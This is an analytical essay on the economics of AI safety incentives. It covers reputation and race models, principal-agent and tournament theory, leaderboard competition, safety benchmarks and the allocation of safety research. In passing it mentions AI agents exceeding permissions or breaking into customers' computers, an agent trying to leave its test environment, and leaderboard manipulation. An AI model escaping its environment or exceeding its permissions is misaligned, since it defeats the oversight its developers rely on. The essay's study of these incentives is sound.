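A reputation that a firm cannot sell also has a disadvantage, because owners who plan to close the firm have less to lose as the closing date approaches. Suppose they plan to close it in ten years. The remaining income from customers' trust is worth about 116, so the expected loss from a failure is 5.8 a year, less than the 10 they would save by cutting safety work. They stop protecting the reputation once fewer than 23 years remain. If they could sell it for its full value when they left, they would have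 300 to lose until the last day.

A company can have a short time horizon even if nobody plans to close it. A developer that expects a race as short as Gan's 18-month takeoff period will care about its current customers' trust only if that trust will still matter after the race.

The economist David Kreps argued that a market for names could solve the problem of short horizons. An owner about to retire has a reason to keep promises if the next owner will pay more for a good name. Later models cast doubt on how well this works. In *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999), a firm's name is its only asset and customers cannot see when it changes hands. Careless owners always buy some of the good names, because no equilibrium exists in which only good owners buy them. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure,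 so a seller benefits from a good record. But customers who rely on that record may be dealing with a worse firm than the one that earned it.

Mailath and Samuelson, in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, reach a similar conclusion from a model with competent and inept firms. Competent firms are most likely to buy average names, which they hope to improve, while an inept firm can profit from buying an excellent name and depleting its reputation. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that better sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, although trade in trademarks can lower what a good reputation earns them while they are working. Filipovich (2000) asks whether selling names reduces cheating near the end of a firm's life. In the economies examined, which have a limited number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers,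 trade in names never improves the outcome and sometimes makes it worse.

The sale of a leading AI company would be public, unlike the hidden sales in Tadelis's models, so customers could decide whether to trust the new owner. If they trusted the founders personally, the company would be worth less to a buyer, because the founders couldn't sell that trust. They could take it to their next company, along with the record of any failure.

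### When one firm's failure damages them all

People who hear that an AI system helped someone carry out a cyberattack may blame AI companies in general. The companies then have a collective reputation, meaning one that all firms in an industry share.

The economist Jean Tirole developed a theory of collective reputation in the 1990s. Outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they judge a member partly by how its group has behaved. In a group with a bad name, a member gains less from behaving well because outsiders distrust it anyway. Bad behaviour can therefore continue after the people who started it have left. Klein and Leffler mention a related problem that arises when buyers cannot tell firms apart. One firm's poor quality then reduces the whole industry's future sales, and each firm lets its quality fall.

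Suppose four firms in the example share the damage from any failure equally. A failure that does 300 of damage costs the firm responsible only 75. Its expected loss is 3.75 a year, which no longer outweighs the saving of 10, so it cuts its safety work. The other three do the same. Each firm saves 10 a year but can expect to lose 15 from the failures of all four, so they would all be better off if none had cut.

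The incentive is weaker here because the firms share the damage. If a failure instead cost every firm the full 300, the firm responsible would still expect to lose 15 a year and would keep its safety work. But it would ignore the damage to the others, so if cutting that work saved 20, the firm would cut it, even though the four firms together could expect to lose 60.

A collective reputation can also give firms a reason to share safety findings. Suppose that each of the four firms has a 5 percent chance of failure each year, and one finds a method that lowers any firm's chance to 1 percent. If customers judge each firm separately, the method is worth 12 a year to the firm that found it, and publishing it only helps rivals match that firm's record. If the four share the damage from each failure, the method is worth 3 a year to the firm when kept secret and 12 when published, because its rivals'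 failures hurt it too.

Neither kind of reputation ensures that somebody develops the method. If it costs 20 a year, no firm will pay for it alone, even though it would save the four firms a combined 48 a year. Separate reputations encourage safety work that customers can see and credit to one firm, which is mostly private safety work. A firm that publishes an alignment method improves its rivals' products as well as its own, so customers who compare the products may see no difference. Researchers choosing an employer may be better able than customers to recognise who did the work, which might benefit the firm.

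### When customers' names are at risk but the provider's is not

In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and the competing firms it supplies, only the firms' reputations are at risk. A firm whose chatbot gives bad advice loses customers' trust or pays a penalty, but the provider does not. Tsoy makes this assumption because providers are hard to hold responsible when they do not fully control how firms train and use the models.

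The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The fee is higher for a safer model. The firms add their own training and decide how much to sell. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before.

The firms' rivalry over sales leads them to do more safety training than would be best for the industry. According to the formulas, with four firms and a substitutability of one-half, a firm's own profit is twice as sensitive to its accident costs as the industry's total profit is. If accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, the firms use about 41 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry. But competition also lowers profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from preventing accidents. As more firms enter, each would pay for less safety on its own.

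Tsoy's formulas imply that if accidents became twice as costly to the firms, perhaps because customers remembered them for longer, the firms would raise their safety data by another 41 percent. But as long as the firms were doing some of the training themselves, all the extra safety work would be private, and the provider would do no more than before. The firms add whatever they need to reach the level they want, so the provider's training only saves them the cost of collecting the same data, and that saving doesn't depend on how much an accident costs. When accidents become more costly, the provider does more only if it already does so much that the firms have stopped training.

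In an extension of the model, if existing liability moves from the firms to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and both sides train as much as before. New liability raises safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it can reduce training by making AI less profitable to use. A moderate minimum standard for the provider works better when the firms still do some training. It increases the industry's profit because it makes the provider do work that all the firms want but none will pay for separately.

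These results assume that accident costs are small compared with profits, so they don't cover a failure that could bankrupt a firm. Many AI developers also sell products under their own names, unlike the provider in Tsoy's model. Tsoy expects that competition among providers would lower their fees but not change how much safety training they do. But in the simplest version of the model with competing providers, firms are matched with providers at random, so a provider cannot win customers with a better safety record.

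### The advantage of being first with a safe system

Customers' trust can also reward a firm for releasing a system early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide in the next period. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. The firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety.

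A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to user data, better AI tools for building the next model, and the cost of switching products. They note that the larger share can also represent a premium for a system that customers know is safe. In that case, the firm that risked an early release benefits from a reputation for safety.

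Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and private tests would find every fault. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its firm 1. A firm that releases early and alone can expect to lose 0.10 in the first period. The two firms would do best jointly if both waited, since they would learn as much from the tests as from a release.

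But if the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market, it gains 30 percentage points over an equal split whenever both systems prove safe. When the systems have the same faults, both prove safe 45 percent of the time, so the expected gain from going first is 0.135. This is more than the expected loss, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

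If the faults are unrelated, both systems prove safe only about 20 percent of the time, and going first is worth 0.061, which is less than the loss of 0.10 from releasing alone. But if both firms release early, they split the market and each expects to lose only 0.05. Each firm therefore waits if it expects its rival to wait, and releases early if it expects its rival to do so. With a first-mover share of 60 percent instead of 80, both firms wait whether or not their systems share faults. Choi and colleagues think that AI systems may well share faults because companies build many of them from a few underlying models.

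Damage to a firm's reputation after a failure has the opposite effect. If it increased the loss caused by an unsafe release from 1 to 1.5, both firms would wait in all these cases. Reputation therefore encourages caution in this model only if customers punish an unsafe release heavily enough to offset the reward for being first with a safe one.

Less accurate tests can make the firms wait longer than is best for their combined profit. Suppose the two systems have the same faults, each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm releases early, it can expect to earn 0.04 over the two periods, while its rival uses the safety knowledge from that release for free and earns 0.16. If both wait, each earns about 0.07. Neither firm wants to go first, although a single early release would raise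 their combined profit from 0.14 to 0.20.

The public bears part of the harm from that experiment. Choi and colleagues find that society would be better off if both firms waited when a failure would be very harmful and the two periods matter about equally. An early release can be bad for the public even when the firms would jointly welcome it.

For a single firm, the right liability depends on how much of the benefit the firm collects. If consumers gain twice as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. If it paid for all the harm, it would wait longer to release the system than is best for society. With two firms, liability set this way aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the first firm's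 advantage, for example through public support for models that anyone can download and run. If that is not enough, they think direct regulation of releases is justified.

### Failures too large for customers to punish

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. In the repeated-sales example, a failure that destroys the company's reputation costs it 300, whether the failure harms a hundred people or a million. If the safety work prevents a disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, dropping the work saves the company 10 and adds an expected loss of only 0.3 a year, though the expected harm to the public could be thousands of times larger than that loss.

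A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no customers to choose a safer company. Careful developers lose their reputations and future profits along with the careless one, so their care earns them no advantage. As in Tan's model, a loss that all developers share does little to deter one that expects its rivals to go ahead.

Customers' reactions to smaller failures may still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the same safety work helps prevent both. A company that monitors its AI agents to stop them breaking into customers' computers may also notice behaviour that would be much more dangerous in a more capable system. But research that is useful only for systems that don't exist yet doesn't improve the company's record with its current customers.

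## Models of incentives inside one company

Most race and reputation models treat a company as a single decision-maker. In practice, leaders set goals, budgets and bonuses, and teams decide how to spend their time. If leaders can see progress in capability more clearly than progress in safety, they may get less safety work than they want, even if they value it highly. Economists have studied the same problem in schools, building firms and sales departments.

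### Rewarding the work that leaders can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but cannot measure all of them equally well. One of their examples is teachers' pay. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so paying teachers by test results gives them a reason to neglect what the tests don't measure.

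In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals its cost in time and fatigue. If effort on two tasks is fully interchangeable, that cost depends only on the total, so a worker who does some of both tasks must satisfy:

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the effort spent on each task, α₁ and α₂ are the rewards per unit of effort, and C′ is the cost of one more unit of effort. If α₁ is higher than α₂, the worker moves all effort to the first task. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, α₂ is zero, and the employer can keep the worker doing both tasks only by setting α₁ to zero as well.

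Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks. Flat pay is then best if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the measured task is worth nothing without it. The model fits some pay practices. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A bonus might tempt these managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

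The conflict between tasks is weaker when work on one makes the other easier. Tools that a team builds to debug a model may also help it investigate dangerous behaviour, so a reward for capability could lead to more safety work. But this only happens if work on capability reduces the effort the team itself needs for safety. If customers insist on safety, as buyers of autonomous cars may, the company has a reason to want both kinds of work, but a team whose bonus depends only on capability does not.

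### A team with ten units of effort

In an invented example, a research team divides ten units of effort between capability and safety. Its members like both kinds of work but tire of each, so the first unit of either is worth 10 to them, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. With flat pay, they do five units of each. The value to the company is the number of capability units multiplied by the number of safety units, which is 25 here, the most that ten units can produce.

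The leaders can count capability results but not safety results, and they offer a bonus of 4 per unit of capability work. The team now does seven units of capability work and three of safety work, and the company gets 21. If the bonus were 10, the team would do no safety work and the company would get nothing, even though the leaders value safety just as much in all three cases.

A bonus for capability work can also make people work more, which may outweigh this loss even if they do less safety work. If the bonus of 4 raised the team's total effort to 12 units, the team would do eight units of capability work and four of safety work. The company would get 32, which is more than under flat pay, although the team would do less safety work.

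### Competing for rank

Companies often reward people for doing better than their colleagues. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, model two identical workers who compete for a fixed prize. Each worker's output depends on effort and luck. The one with the higher output gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, however close the result. When both choose their best level of effort, they satisfy:

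C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

A worker aims for an average output of μ, and C′(μ) is the cost of raising it by one more unit. The prize gap is W₁ − W₂. The function g is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. When g(0) is high, the workers often have nearly equal luck, so a little extra effort adds more to the chance of winning. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π). Halving σ therefore doubles the reward for extra effort.

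Suppose two teams like the one in the example compete for a prize gap of 100, and the company ranks them by a capability score. Each unit of capability work adds one point to a team's score, and luck varies the score with a standard deviation of 7 points. One more unit raises a team's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, so it is worth about 4 to the team. At that value, each team does seven units of capability work and three of safety work. If a better test halves this standard deviation, another unit is worth about 8. Each team still wins half the time, but now does nine units of capability work and one of safety work.

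A company could prevent this by halving the prize gap when it adopts the better test. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the best prize gap for the workers and the firm is smaller when luck matters less. More precise ranking therefore strengthens the incentive to work harder only if the prizes stay the same. Luck must also matter enough in the model for both workers to settle on a stable level of effort. The model has only one task. When the ranking covers everything the employer wants, tournaments can be as efficient as paying per unit of output.

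Ranking can also be fairer than a fixed target. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* finds that ranking works better than individual contracts if a shock that affects everyone's output varies enough. For example, a chip shortage that slows every research team would make them all miss their targets but might not change their ranking. Economists have tested tournament models in laboratory experiments, but the models apply to AI companies only by analogy.

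### Leaderboards, promotions and computing power

A public leaderboard ranks AI models by test scores or users' preferences. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, by Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), applies Lazear and Rosen's formula to two developers competing on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They note that the top model gets a disproportionate share of attention, usage and later contracts. In the model, both developers put more effort into activities that raise heavily weighted parts of the score, and less into expensive ones. Customers and investors determine the prize gap between first and second place here, so company leaders can't reduce it when the ranking becomes more precise.

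*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing investment among several abilities to raise their chance of winning head-to-head comparisons. Each ability has a fixed weight in the score. A developer has no reason to invest in an ability with zero weight unless the work also improves one that has weight. Under a common scoring formula, a small improvement raises the win rate most when two AI models are evenly matched. It adds less than half as much against a rival that the improved model already beat 88 percent of the time.

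Raman and colleagues also examined data from LM Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Developers improved more in categories where they lagged, and more models came close to the top. This would fit developers responding to rankings, but catching up may also be easier than leading. Developers also kept distinct strengths, so competition did not push them all towards the same mix of abilities. The data do not show whether developers diverted effort from safety work to make these improvements.

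Some of the effort to raise a model's ranking may not improve the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that manipulation can cheaply and substantially change rankings based on users' preferences. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that private testing and selective disclosure can distort these rankings. Such a ranking can respond reliably to effort and still be a poor guide to quality.

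Promotion is another kind of prize. Lazear and Rosen point out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, although their skills cannot have. They explain the higher salary as an incentive for everyone who wants the job. If an AI company promotes people mainly for successful launches and high benchmark scores, junior managers have a reason to favour that work for years before a promotion is available.

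Teams may also compete for computing power. OpenAI, for example, has allocated it through internal requests. A capability team can often support its request with a forecast of higher test scores or revenue, while a safety team may be able to offer only a better understanding of a danger that might not arise. If leaders rank requests by expected measurable results, the safety team can lose even when its project is worth more to the company.

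### Tools that no team pays for

Suppose that ten product teams could all use a tool that detects when an AI agent exceeds its permissions. The tool would take 20 weeks of work to build and would save each team three weeks. The company would gain ten weeks overall, but a team that built the tool alone would lose 17. If the teams competed for promotions, that team would fall behind the nine that used the tool without helping to build it.

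*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a similar case at a company that wanted a library of reusable designs and software. The engineers all worked for the same employer, but each had a separate deadline and could finish sooner by not documenting their work for others. As a result, the library did not develop as planned.

A company's leaders can solve this problem more easily than separate companies can, because they can order one team to build the tool and pay for it centrally. But they still need to know what the tool is worth. Teams have a reason to understate how much they would use it if they expect to share the cost, and to exaggerate if they expect to get it free. If the tool would also help other developers, a central budget based on the company's own teams' needs will leave out that benefit.

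### Credit for an accident that did not happen

A safety team's success can be hard to recognise even afterwards. If careful work reduces a product team's chance of a serious accident from 10 to 5 percent a year, a careful team has a 90 percent chance of a clean record after two years, and a careless one has an 81 percent chance. A manager who promotes people based on this record will often reward carelessness. Luck affects the result so much that even a large prize for avoiding accidents gives a team little reason to take more care.

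Repenning and Sterman found a related problem in more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. Companies promoted people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute and paid less attention to those who had prevented trouble. When the rescuers became senior managers, they tended to favor people like themselves.

Neglecting prevention can also look like success for a while. When managers demand more output, staff may skip maintenance and training, which raises output before the damage appears. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers see the equivalent of six extra hours of productive work per person each week, but only two come from harder work and the rest from skipped training and improvement work. The managers overestimate the benefit of their pressure threefold, and when performance later falls, they may blame the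 staff and demand still more.

Repenning and Sterman saw these patterns in almost every organisation they studied. Their case studies explain how prevention can lose support, but they predate today's AI companies and do not measure how much safety work such companies lose this way. An AI company may learn from near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. Rewarding staff for finding near misses would give them some credit before an accident happens, although it could encourage them to report trivial ones.

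### Flat pay and separate budgets

If bonuses for capability draw effort away from safety, a company could stop paying them. In the example, the team would go back to dividing its effort equally. But a company can't remove every reward for capability. Rival employers may still offer higher salaries to researchers who have built impressive models, and staff who own shares gain when a successful launch raises the company's value. The company would also lose any extra work that the bonuses would have produced.

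Another solution is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer has two identical workers and many small tasks. The employer does best by making only one worker responsible for each task and giving one of them all the tasks that are easiest to measure. That worker gets strong rewards and works harder, while the other gets weaker rewards and a lighter load. If a company divided the ten-unit team this way, it could pay bonuses for capability to half the staff without drawing the other half away from safety.

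Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that employers cannot always assign tasks, such as producing a large output and maintaining its quality, to different workers. AI developers have the same difficulty because the researchers who choose a model's training data affect both its abilities and its safety. A separate safety team may only be able to test the result. Separate teams work better for research projects and testing tools that do not depend on the capability team's daily decisions.

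Safety staff also need a budget that capability teams cannot take. Leaders can reserve computing power in advance, as OpenAI did when it pledged 20 percent of what it had secured to one safety team. A reserve protects safety work only if leaders honour it when a launch is late and another team wants the chips. Leaders must also decide how large the reserve should be, which requires estimating the value of work that is hard to measure.

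### The right to stop a release

An employer can also restrict what people do. Holmstrom and Milgrom study which private activities an employer should allow during working hours, assuming it is easier to forbid an activity than to limit it. The harder the main job is to measure, the weaker its rewards should be and the more activities the employer should forbid. They suggest this is one reason bureaucracies have so many rules.

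A veto over releases works in a similar way, because it reduces what a team can gain by neglecting safety. Suppose the team in the example gets its bonus of 4 per unit only if a reviewer confirms that it has done five units of safety work. The team then divides its effort equally, as it would with flat pay. But the reviewer has to recognise adequate safety work, which the leaders could not measure when they designed the bonus. Judging whether one model is ready for release may be easier than measuring each researcher's contribution, but some dangers will go undetected either way.

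The reviewer also needs protection. Delaying a launch visibly hurts the business, but the company may never know whether the delay prevented an accident. If the executives responsible for the launch control the reviewer's pay or promotion, the reviewer has a reason to approve it. A veto mostly encourages private safety work, because a team can win approval by fixing its own product.

### Staff who care about safety

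Some people will do safety work without a bonus because they think it matters. If each unit of safety work were worth 4 more to the team in the example, this would cancel the effect of the capability bonus, and the team would again do five units of each. This motivation is especially useful for work that nobody can measure, and it can extend to benefits for people outside the company. A company can recruit people who have it and let them choose their own projects.

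Promotions can gradually weaken the effect of researchers' personal commitment to safety. Researchers who put more effort into safety than their colleagues will score lower on a capability ranking, so they are less likely to become the managers who assign staff and computing power. Even a committed researcher depends on the company's budget if testing an idea takes thousands of chips.

### When a safety benchmark becomes the target

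A company could instead measure safety better and reward it directly. A team that earns a bonus for both safety and capability work has less reason to work only on capability, but a benchmark covers only part of safety.

Suppose that the ten-unit team can do two kinds of safety work. It can train the model to pass a test of known dangerous requests, or it can look for unknown faults. The members' interest in each kind of work falls as before, and capability work still earns a bonus of 4 per unit. The table shows what happens when the company adds a bonus of 3 for each unit of work on the test:

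| Rewards | Capability | Safety test | Search for unknown faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bonus only | 6 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| Bonuses for capability and the safety test | 5 units | 4 units | 1 unit |

With the new bonus, safety work rises from four units to five, but the search for unknown faults falls by half. Whether the company is safer depends on how much of the danger the test covers. If nobody has thought to test for the most serious faults, the bonus may increase the risk.

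Haupt and colleagues show that this problem remains even when a benchmark's designer wants only what is best for society. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for an item is its social value multiplied by x/(x + rs). Here x is how easily developers can improve the item, s is the noise in its score, and r is how much developers dislike risk. When rs equals x, the item should get half the weight its social value alone would justify. A serious danger that only unreliable tests can detect may therefore get a low weight.

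Cost also affects which improvements developers pursue. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improving a small model's answers to questions from common benchmarks. For half the questions, the cheapest method was to train the model further on examples of good answers. For another 14 percent, it was longer initial training, at a median cost about 29 times as high. A score that counts all questions equally would encourage developers to work on the ones that are cheap to improve. The study used models far smaller than leading systems, and its measure of social value covered workers' preferences but not safety, so the figures show only how uneven the costs can be.

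Some safety benchmarks may not measure safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A team whose bonus depends on such a benchmark could earn it by training a larger model. Staff may also raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, as a teacher in South Carolina did in 1989 by giving students the answers to a statewide test.

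A separate public safety ranking could still help developers that want to be known for safety. In the model from *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a developer gains from having the top model on any leaderboard it considers important, and different leaderboards can matter to different customers. A company could reward one team for its place on a safety leaderboard and pay another a flat wage to look for dangers that the leaderboard misses.

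## Models for dividing safety effort between teams, current systems and successors

Even a company that rewards safety work well has to decide which safety work to do. Its staff can fix a known fault in the current system, monitor how people use it, protect it from theft, or do research that will also make successor systems safer. These jobs compete for people, computing power and access to the newest model, which a company may restrict to a few staff before release. They also compete for calendar time, which a company can't buy.

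### The equal-marginal-return rule

Economists' general rule for dividing a scarce resource is that the last unit should do as much good in each use. For safety work, the last researcher assigned to each job should reduce expected harm by the same amount. Otherwise the company could prevent more harm by moving someone to another job.

In an invented example, a company has seven safety researchers. The table shows how many units of expected harm each additional researcher would prevent:

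| Researcher added | Fixing the current model | Monitoring | Research for successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The company does best with two researchers on fixes, two on monitoring and three on research for successors, who together prevent 47 units of harm. The last person added prevents 6 units on fixes, 5 on monitoring and 5 on research for successors. These numbers can't match exactly because the company can't split a person. Moving anyone would still make the total worse, because they would prevent at most 4 units in the new job. The first researcher on fixes prevents the most harm, but research for successors gets the most staff because its returns fall more slowly as staff are added.

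A model should compare teams on each scarce resource separately. A monitoring team may have spare chips but too few engineers, while a research team has engineers waiting for chips. Both teams could do more if they traded chips for engineering time, even if their budgets are equal.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule to one company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants the lowest risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late each level of capability arrives. If no other limit interferes, the last unit of computing power is worth the same in all three uses at the best division. Its value in safety research is the extra knowledge it produces multiplied by the total hazard still ahead, because knowledge lowers every later hazard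 by the same proportion.

### Why the rule is hard to apply

Nobody can fill in a table like the one above for real safety work. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that the productivity of safety research is unknown.

In the paper on allocation, Gan tests how much a regulator's uncertainty about safety research raises the probability of catastrophe. The regulator must fix the three shares before learning which of 13 versions of safety research is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not speed up capability, the regulator's cautious choice keeps the probability within 0.15 percentage points of what the best of the tested rules would achieve with full information. Where safety work does speed up capability, not knowing this can raise the probability by 5.9 points. So, in this test, learning whether safety work also advances capability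 is more useful than learning exactly how productive it is. But the model treats safety research as a single activity, so leaders can't use it to choose between monitoring and alignment research.

Minimum team sizes cause another difficulty. Suppose that research for successors achieves nothing with one or two people but prevents 18 units of harm with three. A manager who adds one researcher at a time would never start it, and the seven researchers would prevent only 35 units by working on fixes and monitoring. If three of them moved to research for successors together, the total would rise to 47. Leaders therefore have to compare whole plans as well as the effect of adding one researcher.

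Some research must also happen in sequence. If a project has three stages of six months, and each depends on the results of the one before, a company cannot finish it in six months by hiring three times as many people. A company that waits until the danger is obvious may not have enough time for the work, even if it has the money.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

In the model that Gan uses for racing laboratories, safety knowledge is a stock that grows as long as research continues. Each month adds:

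0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, with a baseline of 5 percent. Half of the learning at that baseline needs no dedicated computing power. A laboratory might learn that half by studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling it takes four times the computing power.

A stock S of safety knowledge multiplies the hazard at any later time by e^(−S). The hazard comes from having a model in use, which adds danger every month, and from training a stronger model, which adds danger with each gain in capability. Knowledge lowers both parts in the same proportion, so it makes both current systems and their successors safer. A monitor built for one product reduces only the danger from using that product.

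At the baseline share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. A year adds 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, to the stock, and e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. Quadrupling the share to 20 percent doubles the half that depends on computing power, so learning becomes 1.5 times as fast. The stock then grows by 1.55 in a year, which leaves about 0.21 of the later hazard. The same formulas give these results for other shares:

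| Share of computing power for safety research | Speed of learning | Later hazard remaining after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.21 |

The first 5 percentage points cut the remaining hazard by 40 percent, and the next 15 cut it by 40 percent again.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed the square root and the equal split between the two kinds of learning. He chose the learning rate of 0.086 to match the AI Futures Project's scenario, where strict safety rules lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and treated those rules as a 12-month pause in capability research. If research were only a quarter as productive, a year at the 5 percent share would leave 77 percent of the later hazard instead of 36 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, uses the same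 equations and rate, so it doesn't independently support them.

### Fixes that expire

Suppose a developer will release three models, each in use for a year, and that without safety work they would cause 10, 20 and 40 units of expected harm. In the first year, the developer can pay for a fix that halves the harm from the first model but doesn't help later ones, or spend the same money on a year of research at Gan's baseline rate, which helps only from the second model onwards.

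The fix prevents 5 units of harm. The research prevents 64 percent of the remaining 60 units, or about 39. A developer that bought a new fix every year would prevent only 35 units, at three times the cost. The fix is the better choice only if the later models would together cause less than about 8 units of harm.

This assumes that the knowledge keeps its full value, as it does in Gan's baseline. A new way of building AI systems could make older findings less useful. If only half the knowledge carried over to each new model, the research would prevent about 17 units of harm, which is still more than the fix would prevent.

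A developer can't always put off safety work on its current system in favour of research for later ones. If the current system could cause a catastrophe that ended the whole programme, there would be no later systems for the research to protect. Fixing a fault in the current system may also produce lasting knowledge, if the engineers find out why the fault arose and not only how to suppress it.

The value of each kind of work also depends on how much of the other the developer has done. A fix for the third model would prevent 20 units of harm without the research but only 7 after it, because less harm would be left to prevent. Leaders who add up separate estimates for the two projects will therefore overestimate the benefit of doing both.

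### Early work and late work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons to delay some research. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so early research may address the wrong danger or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought that specific research done at the time could plausibly have less than a tenth the value of the same work done later.

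Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Choosing a better direction, training people and improving an organisation all help for longer if they happen sooner. Persuading others to join can produce many more hours of work later. Ord thought that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if it came early. Research that needs many successive stages also has to start early, though Ord was least certain how much this mattered.

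Ord expected most of the danger from AI to come 25 to 35 years later. A developer that expects to train a dangerous successor within two years can already study similar systems, and has little time left to benefit from recruiting and training researchers. For that developer, Ord's reasoning would favour doing far more direct research now.

In replies to a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, one reader argued that hands-on research teaches things that theory can't, and that it attracts people who want to do research. Another thought that early researchers could do a larger share of the total work. A third objected that early researchers who solve the easiest problems leave harder ones for everyone else, so their advantage is no gain overall.

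Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, prefers earlier work when all else is equal, because nobody knows when the danger will come, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives soon, after only 30 person-years of safety work, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives later, after 600. If the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total, a person-year spent preparing for the early case is worth five times as much as one spent on the later case, even though the early case is less likely. Cotton-Barratt warns in the summary that people may underinvest in preparing for early cases, because nobody can go back and do the work later.

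Gan also finds that safety work should come early. In the allocation model, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. Giving safety research a constant 14.8 percent of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Giving it 25.8 percent for the first three-tenths of the capability gain and 5 percent after that lowers the probability to 52.1 percent, with no greater loss to customers. The best twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and lowers the probability to 51.0 percent.

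Safety knowledge gained early is more useful in this model because more of the danger still lies ahead. Diverting computing power from customers also sacrifices less early on, since the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful to customers. Better tools could justify moving safety work later, but the productivity of safety research would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month and more than triple over the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough.

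This result assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to it rather than the amount. If a fixed share produced more knowledge as the company acquired more chips, the company would lose less by waiting.

### Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

If a company takes the extra computing power for safety research from capability research instead of from customers, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow. In Gan's main case, safety research done this way cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than the same amount of research done with computing power taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, because the company then spends extra months at each dangerous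 level and learns little.

Slowing capability research also harms customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will no longer need for capability research after the takeoff period. If customers could use all those chips at once, the delay would do them so much harm that it would be better to take the computing power for safety from them instead. Slowing capability research would be the less harmful source if customers could use none of the chips.

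The answer also depends on how much capability research a company already does. In Gan's model, once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of computing power, slowing it is the cheaper option regardless of what customers could do with the freed chips. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing capability research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

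### Automated researchers and the case for waiting

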